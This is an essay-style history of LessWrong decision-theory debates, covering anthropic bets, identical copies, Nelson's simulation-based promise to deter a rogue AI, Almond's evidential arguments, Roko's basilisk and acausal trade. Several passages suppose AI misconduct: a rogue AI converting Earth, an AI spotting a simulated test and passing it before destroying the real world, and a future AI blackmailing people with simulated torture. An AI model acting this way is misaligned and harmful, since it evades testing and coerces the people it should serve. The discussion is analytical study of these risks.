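If you wake in a green room, you conclude that the chance of heads is 90%, because eighteen of the twenty copies see green on heads and only two on tails. The bet is then worth 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (−52) = +$5.60, so you say yes. But before you went to sleep, the chance of heads was 50%, so a policy of saying yes on seeing green was worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−52) = −$20, and you would have wanted every copy to refuse.

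A timeless agent who updates makes this mistake, because she knows that all the green-room copies will answer as she does and values the bet at +$5.60. An updateless agent compares the policies and refuses the bet. The problem also arises for agents who don't care about their copies. Yudkowsky gives the same choice to a paperclip maximizer, with a bet that creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. The bet's expected value is +0.6 paperclips after the maximizer sees green and −1 beforehand. He concluded that agents who update on anthropic evidence would rewrite themselves to stop doing so.

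A commenter called Psy-Kosh proposed a version of the problem without copies. Twenty ordinary people agree on a strategy, then each draws a marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green and 2 red marbles or 2 green and 18 red. Those who draw green face the same bet. A person who draws green should be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green, yet the group still loses by saying yes. Yudkowsky accepted that this was the same problem. The example shows that the problem can arise without copies or reasoning from one's own existence.

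The mistake is to use the 90% probability of heads while also treating your choice as controlling everyone's answer. If heads makes you nine times as likely to see green, then nine times as many people see green and reason as you do, and counting the bet's full value for each of them counts the same bet repeatedly. Yudkowsky reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested dividing the responsibility. On heads, a paperclip maximizer is one of eighteen that jointly create a paperclip, and on tails it is one of two that jointly destroy three. The bet is then worth 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1 paperclips, and the agent refuses, as it would have wanted beforehand. Yudkowsky's first reaction was "Ewwww". But in this game, moving to 90% and taking a share of the responsibility always leads to the same choice as keeping 50% and taking full responsibility, because 0.9/18 equals 0.1/2 and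 the division exactly undoes the update.

If a single person wakes in one of the twenty rooms at random, and wins $1 on heads or loses $3 on tails, the calculations before and after she sees green both favour accepting the bet. After she sees green, the bet is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +$0.60. Beforehand, a policy of accepting on green is worth half as much, $0.30, because she sees green only half the time.

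If the coin in the twenty-copy game did land heads, the copies in that world give up $12 between them by refusing, and the only benefit is that the copies in the tails world avoid a loss of $52. So a person who refuses, and who thinks of it as Dai does, is making a sacrifice for copies in a world that turned out differently. One commenter pointed out that with a quantum coin and Everett's many worlds, there would be forty future selves, all of them real, and the duty to refuse would be clear. Yudkowsky deliberately ruled that out by using as his "coin" a binary digit of pi that you haven't looked up, such as the 256th. If that digit is 1, it is 1 in every branch and every distant galaxy, so the copies in the other world are impossible.

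An updateless agent refuses anyway, because it set its weights when it didn't know the digit. This goes beyond Nesov's trade, in which both worlds were possible. A faster thinker might have known the digit of pi before the game began, and so would have had no tails world to protect. The theory doesn't specify how much an agent should know when it sets its weights.

Yudkowsky also worried that if anthropic evidence is worthless, we lose our usual reason for thinking we aren't Boltzmann brains, which is that we see an orderly world. Boltzmann brains are short-lived brains produced by random fluctuations, and physicists have considered universes so old that such brains far outnumber evolved ones. Dai answered that for an updateless AI the statement "I am a Boltzmann brain" has no meaning, since the AI is always both the instances that are Boltzmann brains and the ones that aren't. The closest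 meaningful statement is that most of the good it can do by deciding well is near the latter. A 2010 post, *Another attempt to explain UDT*, expressed the same idea as "You're all your copies at once."

Not everybody accepts that bets like these should decide what to believe. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a much later post, defends evidential decision theorists who update on such evidence. It holds that the rules for updating are justified in their own right as rules of belief, so a conflict with a decision theory is no reason to drop them. On that view, 90% is the right answer in a green room, even if it conflicts with the plan you made before you fell asleep.

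### Whether another identical copy adds value

Yudkowsky had stipulated that you care about every copy, and later in 2009 Dai asked whether we do. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Omega tells you that all of humanity lives in a simulation. A hundred servers in different parts of the real universe run it in perfect sync, with no contact between them, and the organization that pays for them is nearly out of money. It can either (A) shut down all but one server, or (B) gamble its remaining money on a 1% chance of keeping all the servers and a 99% chance of losing them all. The organization is indifferent, so Omega lets you choose.

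If *v*(*n*) is the value of having *n* identical copies, A is worth *v*(1) and B is worth 0.01 × *v*(100). They are equal if each copy counts in full, as utilitarians usually assume about people. Dai preferred A and guessed that most people would. He used the name "identical copy immortality" for the intuition that extra copies add little value, and that losing some matters little as long as one survives. He saw the same intuition in our distaste for an AI that fills the universe with copies of one blissful mind.

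One commenter attributed the preference to ordinary risk aversion. Another replied that risk aversion about money makes sense because a person's first $100 helps them more than their last, so someone who is risk-averse about copies still has to explain why the hundredth copy matters less than the first.

A subtler reply supposed that somebody richer was running another fifty copies and would certainly keep them going. A would then leave 51 copies, and B would leave 150 with a probability of 1% and 50 otherwise, so humanity would survive either way. The commenter thought this made indifference between A and B look more reasonable, and that we are always in this position if we believe in a large multiverse, because some copies of us surely continue elsewhere. But if one copy is as good as many, we should also be indifferent between these options and C, in which the organization switches off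 every server and spends the money on a good time. The commenter still preferred A and B to C, and concluded that indifference between A and B was counterintuitive but not wrong.

This challenges Dai's intuition, as he had already noticed. Copies of us exist in other quantum branches if Everett was right, and in other possible worlds if those count. If one surviving copy is enough, we shouldn't mind dying here, but we do. Dai had no theory of why the intuition should hold for copies on servers but not for copies in other branches.

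Bostrom had argued that if identical experiences don't add up, there is nothing wrong with making a second copy of a brain in agony, and he took this as a reason to think that they do add up. Some readers of Dai's post weren't persuaded. One said that two synchronized copies are one individual in two places, and asked what you would do with nine identical Bobs and one Alice if you had to destroy eight of the ten. This reader thought it obvious that you should destroy Bobs.

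For an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma with its own copy, it doesn't matter whether the copies' payoffs count once or twice, because $3 each is better than $1 each either way. It matters when someone gives up something here to have more of something elsewhere. In Nesov's paperclip trade, humans who agree with Dai may not count the restored humanity in full, and the more it resembles their own, the less they would give up for it. The two humanities would have different histories after the fork, so they wouldn't be identical, but Dai left open how to treat copies that are merely similar.

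The problem is worse in an infinite universe. If Tegmark was right that every arrangement of matter occurs somewhere, every life that a trading partner could offer already exists. Someone who places no value on duplicate lives would then have nothing to gain from trading, though the same argument would give them little reason to save a life at home.

### Which agents run the same computation?

The theories would be of little use if they covered only exact copies on identical machines, and Yudkowsky loosened this requirement in several steps. The predictor can predict Andy's choice without running his computation line by line, just as the young Gauss could add up the numbers from 1 to 100 and get 5050 without doing every sum. The copy's surroundings can also differ from Andy's. If the simulated Andys sit in rooms of every colour except green, and 999 out of 1,000 take one box, the real Andy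 in his green room will almost certainly take one too. This holds even if each Andy thinks that the colour matters and says "since it's red, I'll take one box" or "since it's blue, I'll take one box".

In Yudkowsky's account, two decisions can be the same computation even when their inputs name different people. Mary asks whether Mary should chew gum to do best for Mary, and Norman asks whether Norman should chew it to do best for Norman, but replacing both names with "I" makes these the same question. Two strangers in a Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore share a node, though this depends on a judgement about which differences matter to the answer. The link is weaker if tiny disturbances in the brain can tip Andy's choice, so that 70% of the simulated Andys go one way and 30% the other. Yudkowsky thought this less likely the more Andy chooses for good reasons.

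For a predictor that is only usually right, he drew an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction and attached a probability to it. He called this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and attributed the problem to the diagrams, which don't represent uncertainty about mathematics well. The method also suits prediction better than resemblance. A predictor models Andy, so the arrow naturally runs from Andy's computation to the prediction. When two strangers are somewhat alike and neither models the other, the arrow has no obvious direction, and no single node represents both of them exactly.

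In Dai's theory, the mathematical intuition does the equivalent job. The AI supposes that it returns Y and estimates what this would imply about other programs, including ones that only partly agree with it. In principle this covers similar minds, but it assumes that the AI has good estimates of what a change in its own output would imply about theirs, and nobody knew how to produce such estimates.

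Comments on Yudkowsky's summary showed how much the outcome could depend on agents' beliefs about their opponents. In one example, you submit an AI to play a single round against an AI that Omega supplies. Both get 5 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Omega's AIs are timeless agents who think they are equally likely to face another timeless agent or a causal one. They cooperate because they expect 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 from cooperating and only 1 from defecting. Against them, a causal AI scores 6 and a timeless one scores 5, so even a person who follows timeless decision theory should submit the causal AI.

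Yudkowsky replied that he had designed the theory for cases where the payoff depends on what you decide, whereas here it depends on how your decision is linked to the others'. He also wondered whether Omega's AIs might do better to defect against everyone if you submit a causal player, which would give you a reason not to submit one. That raised the question of who moves first in a timeless negotiation, and he had no answer.

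Yudkowsky then considered whether small groups of similar reasoners could get away with defecting while large ones cooperate, a question that bears directly on agents in other universes. If only a few agents reason as you do, your defection is little evidence of what your opponent will do. But if every small group reasons this way, together they form a large group. You also can't shrink your group by basing your choice on random noise, because others like you will have the same idea. Yudkowsky applied this to the designers of AI on other worlds. Evolved beings who build a friendly AI have probably asked themselves whether to make it a timeless agent, knowing that the choices of other civilizations correlate with theirs. He suspected that most AIs in the universe might be paperclip maximizers that arose by accident, and that the careful designers might be few enough to exploit them. He added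 that, given his understanding at the time, he would never try this in real life.

The opposite approach is to create a link where there isn't one. In *Anthropic Decision Theory*, Armstrong found that a few principles are enough to solve problems like Yudkowsky's rooms when the agents are identical, but not when they differ. For those that differ, he proposed "self-confirming linkings", beliefs about how your decision relates to other people's that are true if everyone holds them. If two unlike agents both believe that they will choose alike, and act on it, they do choose alike. The belief that there is no link also confirms itself if both hold it. Armstrong offered linkings as a practical way to secure certain gains, not as the ideal theory of choice. However, they rely on agents openly promising to act on them, and agents in different universes can't hear each other's promises.

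Trade between copies and trade between strangers are therefore different problems. Two agents with the same source code reason identically until they observe something, and before then they can adopt a policy that serves them both. One contributor to the forum remarked that this hardly feels like trade, and that nobody could yet formalize trade between agents with different code. That difficulty applies to Nesov's agents A and B, on either side of the fork, who had never shared a starting point or a set of goals.

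Nesov later described the parties in a way that allows for such strangers. In his account, an agent is an abstract computation, and a body or machine in a particular world is only an instance of it. If agents A₁ and A₂ have instances in worlds W₁ and W₂, the agents reason about each other and reach a bargain, and each instance then carries out its side by ordinary causal means in its own world. The instances don't trade with each other or affect each other's worlds. The deal requires no contact between the worlds because the reasoning that produces it can go on in both. This also fits Dai's picture, in which the AI is the code S and the worlds are the programs that call it.

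A human being may not have a computation of this kind, because a person's choices depend partly on chance events in the brain, and nobody could predict them perfectly even from a complete description. Nesov's more practical version starts with what the two instances both know about each other, and know that they both know. This common knowledge defines a third computation, far simpler than either instance, that acts as an adjudicator. Each instance commits in advance to follow its output. The instances needn't be copies or even very similar, as long as they follow the same adjudicator and know that they do.

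This shifts the question from how similar two minds are to how much they know about each other. Two instances of the same program may know everything about each other, but a human and an unknown being in another universe may know only that both have thought of trading in this way. An adjudicator built from so little knowledge could settle only the simplest bargains.

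## Simulations, threats and quantum lotteries, 2007 to 2010

An agent that could simulate the other party exactly would not need Nesov's adjudicator, because it could watch what the other party does. In 2007, two years before Nesov wrote about trade between possible worlds, Rolf Nelson proposed using such simulations to make a rogue AI spare humanity. He posted the idea to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI that predated LessWrong. In 2010, Paul Almond argued that running simulations could affect what happens to the people who run them, and the LessWrong contributor Roko argued that a future AI could use similar reasoning to threaten people alive today.

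### Nelson's promise to a rogue AI

Nelson asked his readers to imagine that only two futures are possible. In one, people build a powerful friendly AI in 2040 and all goes well. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to carry out some calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. It has read the whole internet and invented self-replicating machines, and it is about to turn the Earth into computer hardware, which will kill everyone. Nothing people do beforehand can change how likely either future is. Nelson asked what someone in 2007 could do to stop the rogue AI from killing everyone.

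Nelson's answer was to promise publicly what you will do if the future goes well. In 2050, say, you will ask the friendly AI to build a copy of the rogue AI that people might have released, with the same goals, beliefs and observations. You will run the copy until it believes it is about to destroy humanity. If it goes ahead, you will shut it down before it finishes C. If it rewrites itself to be friendly and finds a harmless way to do the calculation, you will let it finish.

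The rogue AI in the bad future has read your promise. It doesn't know whether it is the original in 2040 or the copy in 2050, because both see exactly the same things. Let *s* be the probability that it is the copy, *b* the original's chance of finishing C if it converts the Earth, and *g* the AI's chance if it spares the Earth. The copy gets nothing if it converts the Earth, so converting is worth *b*(1 − *s*), while sparing the Earth is worth *g*. If *b* is 99.9% and *g* is 99%, the AI should spare the Earth whenever *s* is above about 0.9%.

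The rogue AI can reach this conclusion using causal decision theory if it doesn't know whether it is the original or the copy. If it is the copy, its choice causes the reward or the shutdown. The friendly AI can observe what the copy chooses, so it doesn't have to predict the rogue AI's choice. But it does have to work out what the rogue AI would have been like, although nobody ever built it.

Nelson thought that the AIs would be better than people at designing such an offer, so he also proposed a more general promise. In 2050 you would ask the friendly AI which promise you could have made in 2007 would have been most likely to persuade a rogue AI to become friendly, and then act as if you had made it. He saw some danger that the friendly AI would quietly refuse, and pledged to do what he could to prevent that. Keeping a promise only because it would have been a good one to make is much like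 paying Omega in Nesov's mugging, where you never agreed to anything before the coin landed.

The general promise also makes the 2007 announcement less important, because a clever enough rogue AI could work out for itself what a friendly AI would offer. Norman Noman and others on the mailing list revised the scheme along these lines so that nobody gains an advantage by moving first and deterrence runs in more than one direction. In their version, the friendly and rogue AIs of many possible futures simulate each other and cooperate. A rogue AI spares people in its own world, and a friendly AI does something for the rogue AI's goal in the world where people succeeded. One LessWrong contributor thought that Nelson's original fell a few steps short of making sense and that the new version did make sense, at least "in cartoon form", though he was unsure whether the world works like that.

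### Dr. Evil and a list of ways to fail

In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a post on his blog, Nelson noted that the philosopher Adam Elga had made a similar argument in 2004 about people instead of AIs. Elga's Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him, with the same experiences, and will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga argued that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and so should surrender, but Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion. Nelson suspected that Elga would not surrender in Dr. Evil's position, but admitted that nobody could test this.

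Nelson was also open about how his own scheme might fail. Earlier the same month he had listed six possibilities:

- The AI destroys the world before it gets around to wondering whether it is in a simulation. Nelson later added that it might still change its mind and recreate a world for people, which would be a partial success.
- The AI's reasoning departs from the ideal in a way that leads it to reject the idea that it is simulated.
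- The AI's creators believe that their own world is real, so they build in the assumption that the AI's world is real too.
- The AI comes out of an evolutionary process in which acting as though nothing is a simulation proved useful.
- The AI follows something like evidential decision theory and makes a large number of simulated copies of itself.
- The AI's goals refer explicitly to things outside any simulation, or include a refusal to let anyone manipulate it with rewards or punishments, even when giving in would serve its other goals.

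He thought the AI was irrational in the first four cases, because AIs in its position would do better on average if they took the possibility of a simulation seriously. He expected that the scheme would probably fail, but thought that with so much at stake, even a small chance of success might justify the attempt.

### Objections to Nelson's scheme on LessWrong

When LessWrong discussed the scheme in 2010, one contributor argued that a rogue AI has a reason to alter itself, before it looks at the outside world, so that it can't understand such threats. Anyone who simulated the AI in order to threaten it would expect to be moving first, but would find that the simulated AI had already altered itself, making the threat useless.

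One reply was that you could keep the promise whether or not the AI had made itself deaf to it, and that an AI which foresaw this might not bother doing so. Another commenter worked out that deafness is worth *b*(1 − *s*) to the AI, the same as attacking, so it is worthwhile only when the AI thinks it is very unlikely to be a copy. If the simulation is perfect, no evidence can change that estimate, so it depends entirely on the AI's initial beliefs. The commenter advised against building an AI that rejects the argument for thinking it might be simulated.

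A third person asked the objector what counted as a threat. Nelson's proposal looks less like one when compared with doing nothing. Without the scheme, the rogue AI calculates C in the bad future, and nobody builds that AI in the good future. If the rogue AI ignores the promise, almost the same thing happens, except that the friendly AI briefly runs a copy of it and switches it off. Being deaf to the promise therefore doesn't protect the rogue AI from harm, and it means missing the friendly AI's offer to calculate C in the good future if the rogue AI spares people in the bad one. Nelson called this deterrence and the shutdown a punishment, but to an AI that cares about C wherever it is calculated, the proposal is a trade. Deafness would make sense if the friendly AI were going to do something that the rogue AI especially wanted to prevent.

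Other commenters doubted that a simulated reward is worth anything. One said that if someone threatened to torture a simulation of her, she would answer, "Bring on the torture!" She argued that what matters is what happens in the reality that runs the simulation, and that a sensible copy would agree and gladly suffer for the original. The reply was that the distinction makes no difference for the goal Nelson had chosen, because a calculation done inside a simulation is really carried out by physical hardware.

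An AI that did discount simulated results would be much harder to persuade. With the earlier figures, if it gave them a thousandth of their normal weight, it would spare us only if it was more than about 90% sure it was the copy, up from 0.9%.

Simulated paperclips, unlike simulated calculations, may not count toward an AI's goal. A paperclip maximizer that doesn't count them can reason that if it is real, it should destroy us, and that if it is simulated, nothing it does will affect the number of paperclips. A defender accepted this and said the scheme works only on an AI whose goal can be fully satisfied, like finishing a calculation. Bostrom later designed a proposal around AIs with goals that are easy to satisfy.

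That concession was larger than necessary. Nelson's promise requires the AI to give up its own plans entirely and become friendly. An AI that wants a few hundred digits loses almost nothing by doing this, but a paperclip maximizer loses nearly everything. Matolcsi later suggested asking for only one planet and offering planets outside the simulation in return, which a maximizer can agree to as well.

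There were also practical objections. A graduate student in mathematics argued that nobody could promise to simulate an AI for every calculation an AI might want to do, such as finding large primes or computing digits of pi. The student said that at least three constants mattered to their own research alone. The reply was that the friendly AI only needs to simulate a random sample of the AIs that people might have built, since no AI can know in advance whether it is in the sample. Another contributor saw an irony in a happy future that spends all its resources simulating the disasters it avoided.

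It is harder to say whether a very capable AI could tell that it was in a simulation. A simulated AI has never seen reality, so it doesn't know how much detail to expect, but it might still find inconsistencies. One later commenter compared this to car engines whose software detected emissions tests and limited pollution only during them. An AI that could detect a simulation in the same way would pass Nelson's test and then destroy the real Earth.

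### Almond on being kind to simulated people

Nelson wanted to use simulations to influence an AI, while Paul Almond asked what the decision to run simulations implies for the people who make it. In essays published in 2010, he defended evidential decision theory and explored its consequences. He wrote that your choice "meta-causes" similar agents to choose the same way, meaning that it is evidence of their choice but has no physical effect on them. Leslie had used a similar term, "quasi-causing", but only for similar behaviour in beings with a similar nature.

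Almond's argument builds on the idea that we might be in a simulation ourselves. Suppose a fraction *f* of civilizations run simulations, and each of these simulates *n* worlds about as populous as its own. Then the share of worlds that are simulated is *fn*/(*fn* + 1). If *n* is 100, half of all worlds are simulated when 1% of civilizations run simulations, and 98% are when half of civilizations do.

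Almond argues that if your civilization decides to develop the ability to simulate worlds, this is evidence that civilizations in general make the same decision, including any civilization yours might be modelled on. The decision should therefore make you more confident that you are simulated. Once your civilization has the ability, deciding to use it should raise your confidence further, and deciding not to use it should lower it. An evidential decision theorist who would hate to be simulated thus has a reason not to simulate anyone.

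The same reasoning applies to how you treat the people you simulate. If you simulate many worlds in which certain things happen, you may be meta-causing your own simulators to make those things happen to you, so you have a selfish reason to treat simulated people well. As in Drescher's subjunctive reciprocity, your decision to help the people you simulate corresponds to your simulators' decision to help you.

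How much kindness this supports depends on the probabilities. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that somebody is simulating you, and that if they exist, your being kind makes them ten percentage points more likely to be kind to you. Then being kind is worth up to a twentieth of what their kindness would be worth to you. You could reasonably think ten points is much too high. Simulators who want to study their own history might reason much as we do, but others might have purposes we can't guess.

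A causal theorist will object that either somebody is simulating us or nobody is, and nothing we build can change this. An evidential theorist faces a narrower problem, which is that we already know our world has contained a great deal of suffering. Being kind now can't be good news about a past we can already see, just as leaving the thousand dollars can't be good news once you can see the million. Kindness could still be good news about the future, which may be why a later forum post making a similar argument concentrated on simulations with long and pleasant afterlives.

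Almond's reasoning also explains the fifth item on Nelson's list. A rogue AI that reasons evidentially could decide to run a thousand copies of itself in circumstances exactly like its own. It should then conclude that it is probably one of those copies, which face no penalty for destroying humanity, rather than the one Nelson's friendly AI is watching.

On Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, one member welcomed the essays. He had favored causal decision theory until he learned about evidential decision theory, and he said that he and his friends had discussed several of Almond's ideas without writing them down systematically. He concluded that, even for our own sake, we should make sure that simulated people are treated well and that religious fundamentalists don't gain control of enormous computing resources.

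The same member was unsure whether to smoke when a gene causes both smoking and cancer. He understood timeless decision theory as evidential decision theory applied only to the algorithm in your head, and he asked why it shouldn't also apply to genes, which are a kind of algorithm too. Almond's argument can still work under Yudkowsky's restriction, because whether we are simulated depends on other civilizations' *decisions* and not on anything like a gene. But the argument then applies only to civilizations that decide much as we do, and the theory gave no way to identify them.

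### Roko's quantum lottery

Nelson's and Almond's arguments give an agent reasons to be generous, but Roko began with the downsides of generosity. In *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, posted to LessWrong in July 2010, he argued that people who give away most of their money harm a small group, their friends, partners and children, who notice and retaliate, in order to help billions of people by amounts too small for them to notice. He wrote that somebody important to the effort to prevent human extinction had been pressured by a partner to do less of this work, and that Roko's own family and friends thought him weird.

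He offered a way out the next day, in a post called "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Yudkowsky deleted it within hours, so it is known mainly through later accounts. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* is one of the fullest. It is hostile to LessWrong but gives the sequence of events.

The trick depends on Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics. If it is correct and you gamble on a quantum event, a version of you will win in some branch. You commit beforehand to giving all the winnings to the cause, so one version of you makes an enormous donation while nearly all the others lose only the price of a ticket and live normally. Roko combined this with trade between his own branch and unfriendly AIs in other branches.

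If you stake $1,000 on a fair quantum gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of paying a billion dollars, and donate any winnings, the average donation across all branches is still $1,000, the same as donating the money directly. A commercial lottery is worse, because it pays out less than it takes in. The gamble does more good than a direct donation only if a billion dollars in one branch achieves more than $1,000 in each of a million branches. That is possible if a project needs a large sum to get started, but an ordinary gamble in a single world would then have the same advantage.

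Someone might also value having at least one branch in which things go well. A later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention*, considered this idea. One contributor argued that no amount of splitting can raise the expected value of the future. Another replied that it could if value depends on how events are spread across branches, as it might for someone who wants the Mona Lisa to survive in at least one of them. A further objection was that if extinction is still uncertain, ordinary quantum events will produce some branches that avoid it even if nobody uses a quantum lottery.

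### The threat that became Roko's basilisk

Roko's post also contained the argument people remember it for. Yudkowsky had suggested that a friendly AI should pursue humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. More than 150,000 people die every day, so such an AI would prefer to have been built sooner. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself to punishing everyone who had known about the danger of human extinction but had not given all their disposable income to preventing it. People who foresaw the punishment would give more, and the AI would be built earlier.

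A person who had died by then would not be safe, because the AI could punish a simulation of them. Roko thought it would be most likely to punish people who had considered this very argument, since they would be best able to model the AI and respond to its threat. Reading about the threat would then put you in danger, so readers named it after the basilisk, a legendary creature that kills with a glance. Roko suggested that anxious donors could escape by buying a lottery ticket and firmly committing to donate the winnings. This seems to fail even if Roko's assumptions are right, because an AI that wanted more money spent on its creation would gain less from the ticket, on average across the branches, than from a donation of the ticket's price.

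Roko took his argument as a reason *not* to build an AI of the kind that Yudkowsky had proposed. Many later accounts assume instead that he was trying to frighten people into donating, an error that Rob Bensinger corrected in his 2015 post *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. When a commenter said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko answered that he was on the mob's side. He wanted a design that could not use punishment to motivate people who were already trying to help.

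The Alignment Forum's encyclopedia entry *Roko's basilisk* explains the logic with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives before Bob and knows his source code exactly. Bob will do things she likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she hates if she hasn't. If Bob follows causal decision theory, Alice can ignore him, because her decision is already in the past by the time he exists and punishing her would gain him nothing. But if Bob is a timeless or updateless agent, he can treat her accurate model of him as another instance of his own computation, so his decision to punish affects what she expects and therefore what she does.

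The reasoning is the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, except that here it benefits only Bob. The argument troubled people who accepted the new decision theories because they couldn't dismiss it merely by pointing out that the future doesn't cause the past. They already endorsed cooperating with copies whose choices they didn't cause.

### Why the threat fails

Yudkowsky gave other reasons in 2014. To be in Alice's position, you have to know the other agent well enough that your expectations track what it will do. He thought nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail even if they tried. People who hope to trade with a superintelligence face the same difficulty, since they can't model a benevolent one in any more detail than a hostile one.

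Bob also has a reason to cheat. He wants Alice to believe that he will punish her, but once she has paid or refused, actually doing it wastes resources. Failing to carry out the threat would be like getting the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma to cooperate and then defecting. Two AIs that knew each other very well and both wanted to cooperate might be able to rule out such cheating. Yudkowsky asked why Alice would make that effort when it would give a blackmailer a good reason to hurt her.

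The most general reply is that Alice should have a policy of never giving in. Suppose that giving in costs her $10 and gains the blackmailer $10, while carrying out the threat costs her $100 and him $1. If he can predict that she will give in, he profits by threatening her, and she loses $10. If he can predict that she will refuse, he leaves her alone, because carrying out the threat would only lose him money. In a comment on Roko's post, Yudkowsky described the obvious equilibrium as one where you "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail".

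This separates threats from trades. In Nesov's example, A and B each do better than if the other had never thought of them, so each wants the other to know that it will keep its side of the deal. A blackmail victim does worse than if the blackmailer had never thought of her, so she wants him to know that she won't pay. An agent that chooses policies, as Dai's theory recommends, can choose one that keeps its deals and refuses to pay blackmail.

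The policy works only against blackmailers whose behaviour depends on yours. If you refuse one who carries out his threats regardless of your policy, you lose $100, so whether to refuse depends on how common such blackmailers are. Nesov's critics had raised a similar problem with No-mega, the being who rewards people for refusing Omega. A blackmailer may also try to commit himself before you commit to refusing, which leads to a race. Much later, Yudkowsky suggested a way to remove the benefit of committing first. If two people can share $10, and you think $5 each is fair but the other person insists on $6, you accept with a probability slightly below five sixths. He then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so he gains nothing by insisting.

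Nobody had proved that timeless or updateless agents would behave this way, and Yudkowsky said in 2010 that the formal proof would have to wait for a better version of his theory. According to the Alignment Forum entry, nobody has shown that such agents give in to blackmail either, and if they did, that would be a reason to think the theories are mistaken. It can also be hard to tell a threat from a tough offer, as with Nelson's promise, because you have to decide what would have happened if the parties had never considered each other.

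Some objections to Roko's argument don't depend on decision theory. An AI that tortures people for giving too little to charity is unlikely to be what humanity would want on reflection, and Yudkowsky said that if he expected a design to behave like that, he would build a different one. You can also imagine an opposite AI that punishes people who give in to the first, with no more reason to expect either. Roko accepted this objection in 2020, when he compared his argument to Pascal's wager, which says you should believe in God because he might reward you infinitely. Pascal's critics reply that there are many possible gods, who might reward different things.

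### The deletion and the ban

In an angry comment, partly in capital letters, Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and told him not to think about superintelligent blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He then deleted the post and its comments and banned the topic. In a notice, he wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Roko had written that one person at the Singularity Institute was already having nightmares about the idea.

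Many people concluded that Yudkowsky believed the argument. He later explained that it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right about a friendly AI. He was afraid that some other version of the idea might work, and he thought nobody could benefit from reading any version. He was also indignant that Roko had immediately posted the idea publicly, even though Roko himself believed it would get people tortured for knowing it.

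That is a reasonable principle for handling dangerous information, but it worked badly here. The deleted comments included many arguments against the threat, so frightened people lost access to the best reasons not to be afraid. Some of them wrote to RationalWiki for help, because it was almost the only site that discussed the subject. Moderators kept removing comments for years, and contributors who wanted to discuss the matter resorted to hints. One protested by threatening to make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely each time moderators censored a post. Another told Yudkowsky that the censorship made the study of friendly AI look like a joke to scholars outside his circle.

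The ban also left outsiders to reconstruct the argument. RationalWiki's editors at first took the argument for an attempt to promote Yudkowsky's project. A 2014 *Slate* article described LessWrong's members as frightened of the basilisk, though most of those who replied to Roko had rejected his reasoning. Bensinger noted that articles kept calling the basilisk an argument for giving money, but none named anyone who had used it that way.

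LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015. In a survey of the site's current and former readers the following year, 142 of 1,606 people said the basilisk had made them anxious, and another 189 said it had, but only because they worried about everything. About four in five reported no anxiety. The respondents were self-selected, so the figures may not represent the readership.

The effect on the more hopeful idea of trade is harder to measure. Yudkowsky's comment also said that if any part of acausal trade was worth doing, people should leave it to a friendly AI. He still would not say that openly discussing trade with possible superintelligences was safe. LessWrong's contributors kept discussing trade between agents who never meet, but for years they could not openly discuss its best-known misuse or the arguments showing why that misuse fails.

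## How agents that never meet could keep a bargain, 2010 to 2014

Yudkowsky used the phrase "acausal trade" in his reply to Roko in July 2010. By then people on LessWrong had been discussing such trades for a year, but nobody had explained how two agents who never meet could each be confident that the other would keep its side. Vladimir Slepnev, who wrote as cousin_it, later made some progress with an argument that two computer programs can cooperate if each can read the other's code. In March 2012, Joshua Fox and several others wrote a general account of acausal trade for the LessWrong wiki.

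### Trading with someone who may not exist

In the wiki article *Acausal Trade*, which others have since revised, two agents trade acausally when each benefits by predicting what the other wants and doing it. They may have no way to communicate or affect each other, and neither needs direct evidence that the other exists. Drescher's reasoners cooperate because they are alike, but Fox and his co-authors allow the traders to have different goals and ways of thinking, as Nesov's A and B might have.

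Under these proposals, a bargain requires each agent to think it likely enough that a willing partner exists. Both must be clever enough to predict each other, because an agent that foresees its partner's defection will defect too. The weaker agent must also be able to do something the stronger one values.

You can put the first condition in numbers. Suppose doing a favour loses you 1 unit of value, the return favour gains you 5, and any partner who exists will do you the favour if and only if you do yours. Trading is worthwhile if you think the partner is more than 20% likely to exist. But you lose the 1 unit even if nobody is there, so an unlikely partner has to offer you a lot.

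To estimate that chance, an agent might reason from its own case. People know that there are others they have never met, with similar needs and minds. A superintelligence might expect other superintelligences to exist, since greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Fox and his co-authors expect it to do favours for several kinds of possible partner and to put more effort into the more likely ones.

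Their main example has one agent that mostly needs time and another that mostly needs space. Each may find itself in a world rich in one or the other. In a world with plenty of space, the agent that needs time can do little for itself but a great deal for the other, so it works for the other. The agent that needs space does the same in a world with plenty of time. This is Nesov's fork with an added reason why each agent is better at producing what the other wants.

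They also respond to the idea that an agent could back out at the last moment, once the other has committed. A good enough predictor would foresee that too, so the plan gains nothing. The argument holds if the prediction is good, but they say only that each agent can "somehow" predict the other. One reader called the article "full of dubious assertions", but later allowed that it was well organized.

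### Predicting someone who is predicting you

Such a bargain is hard to keep because each agent's choice depends on the other's. Suppose A will keep the bargain only if B will, and B only if A will. A could try to predict B's choice by simulating B. But B decides by simulating A, so the simulated B starts a simulation of A, which starts another simulation of B, and neither agent ever gets an answer. A LessWrong commenter compared this to trying to put a manhole cover through its own manhole by putting it in a box first.

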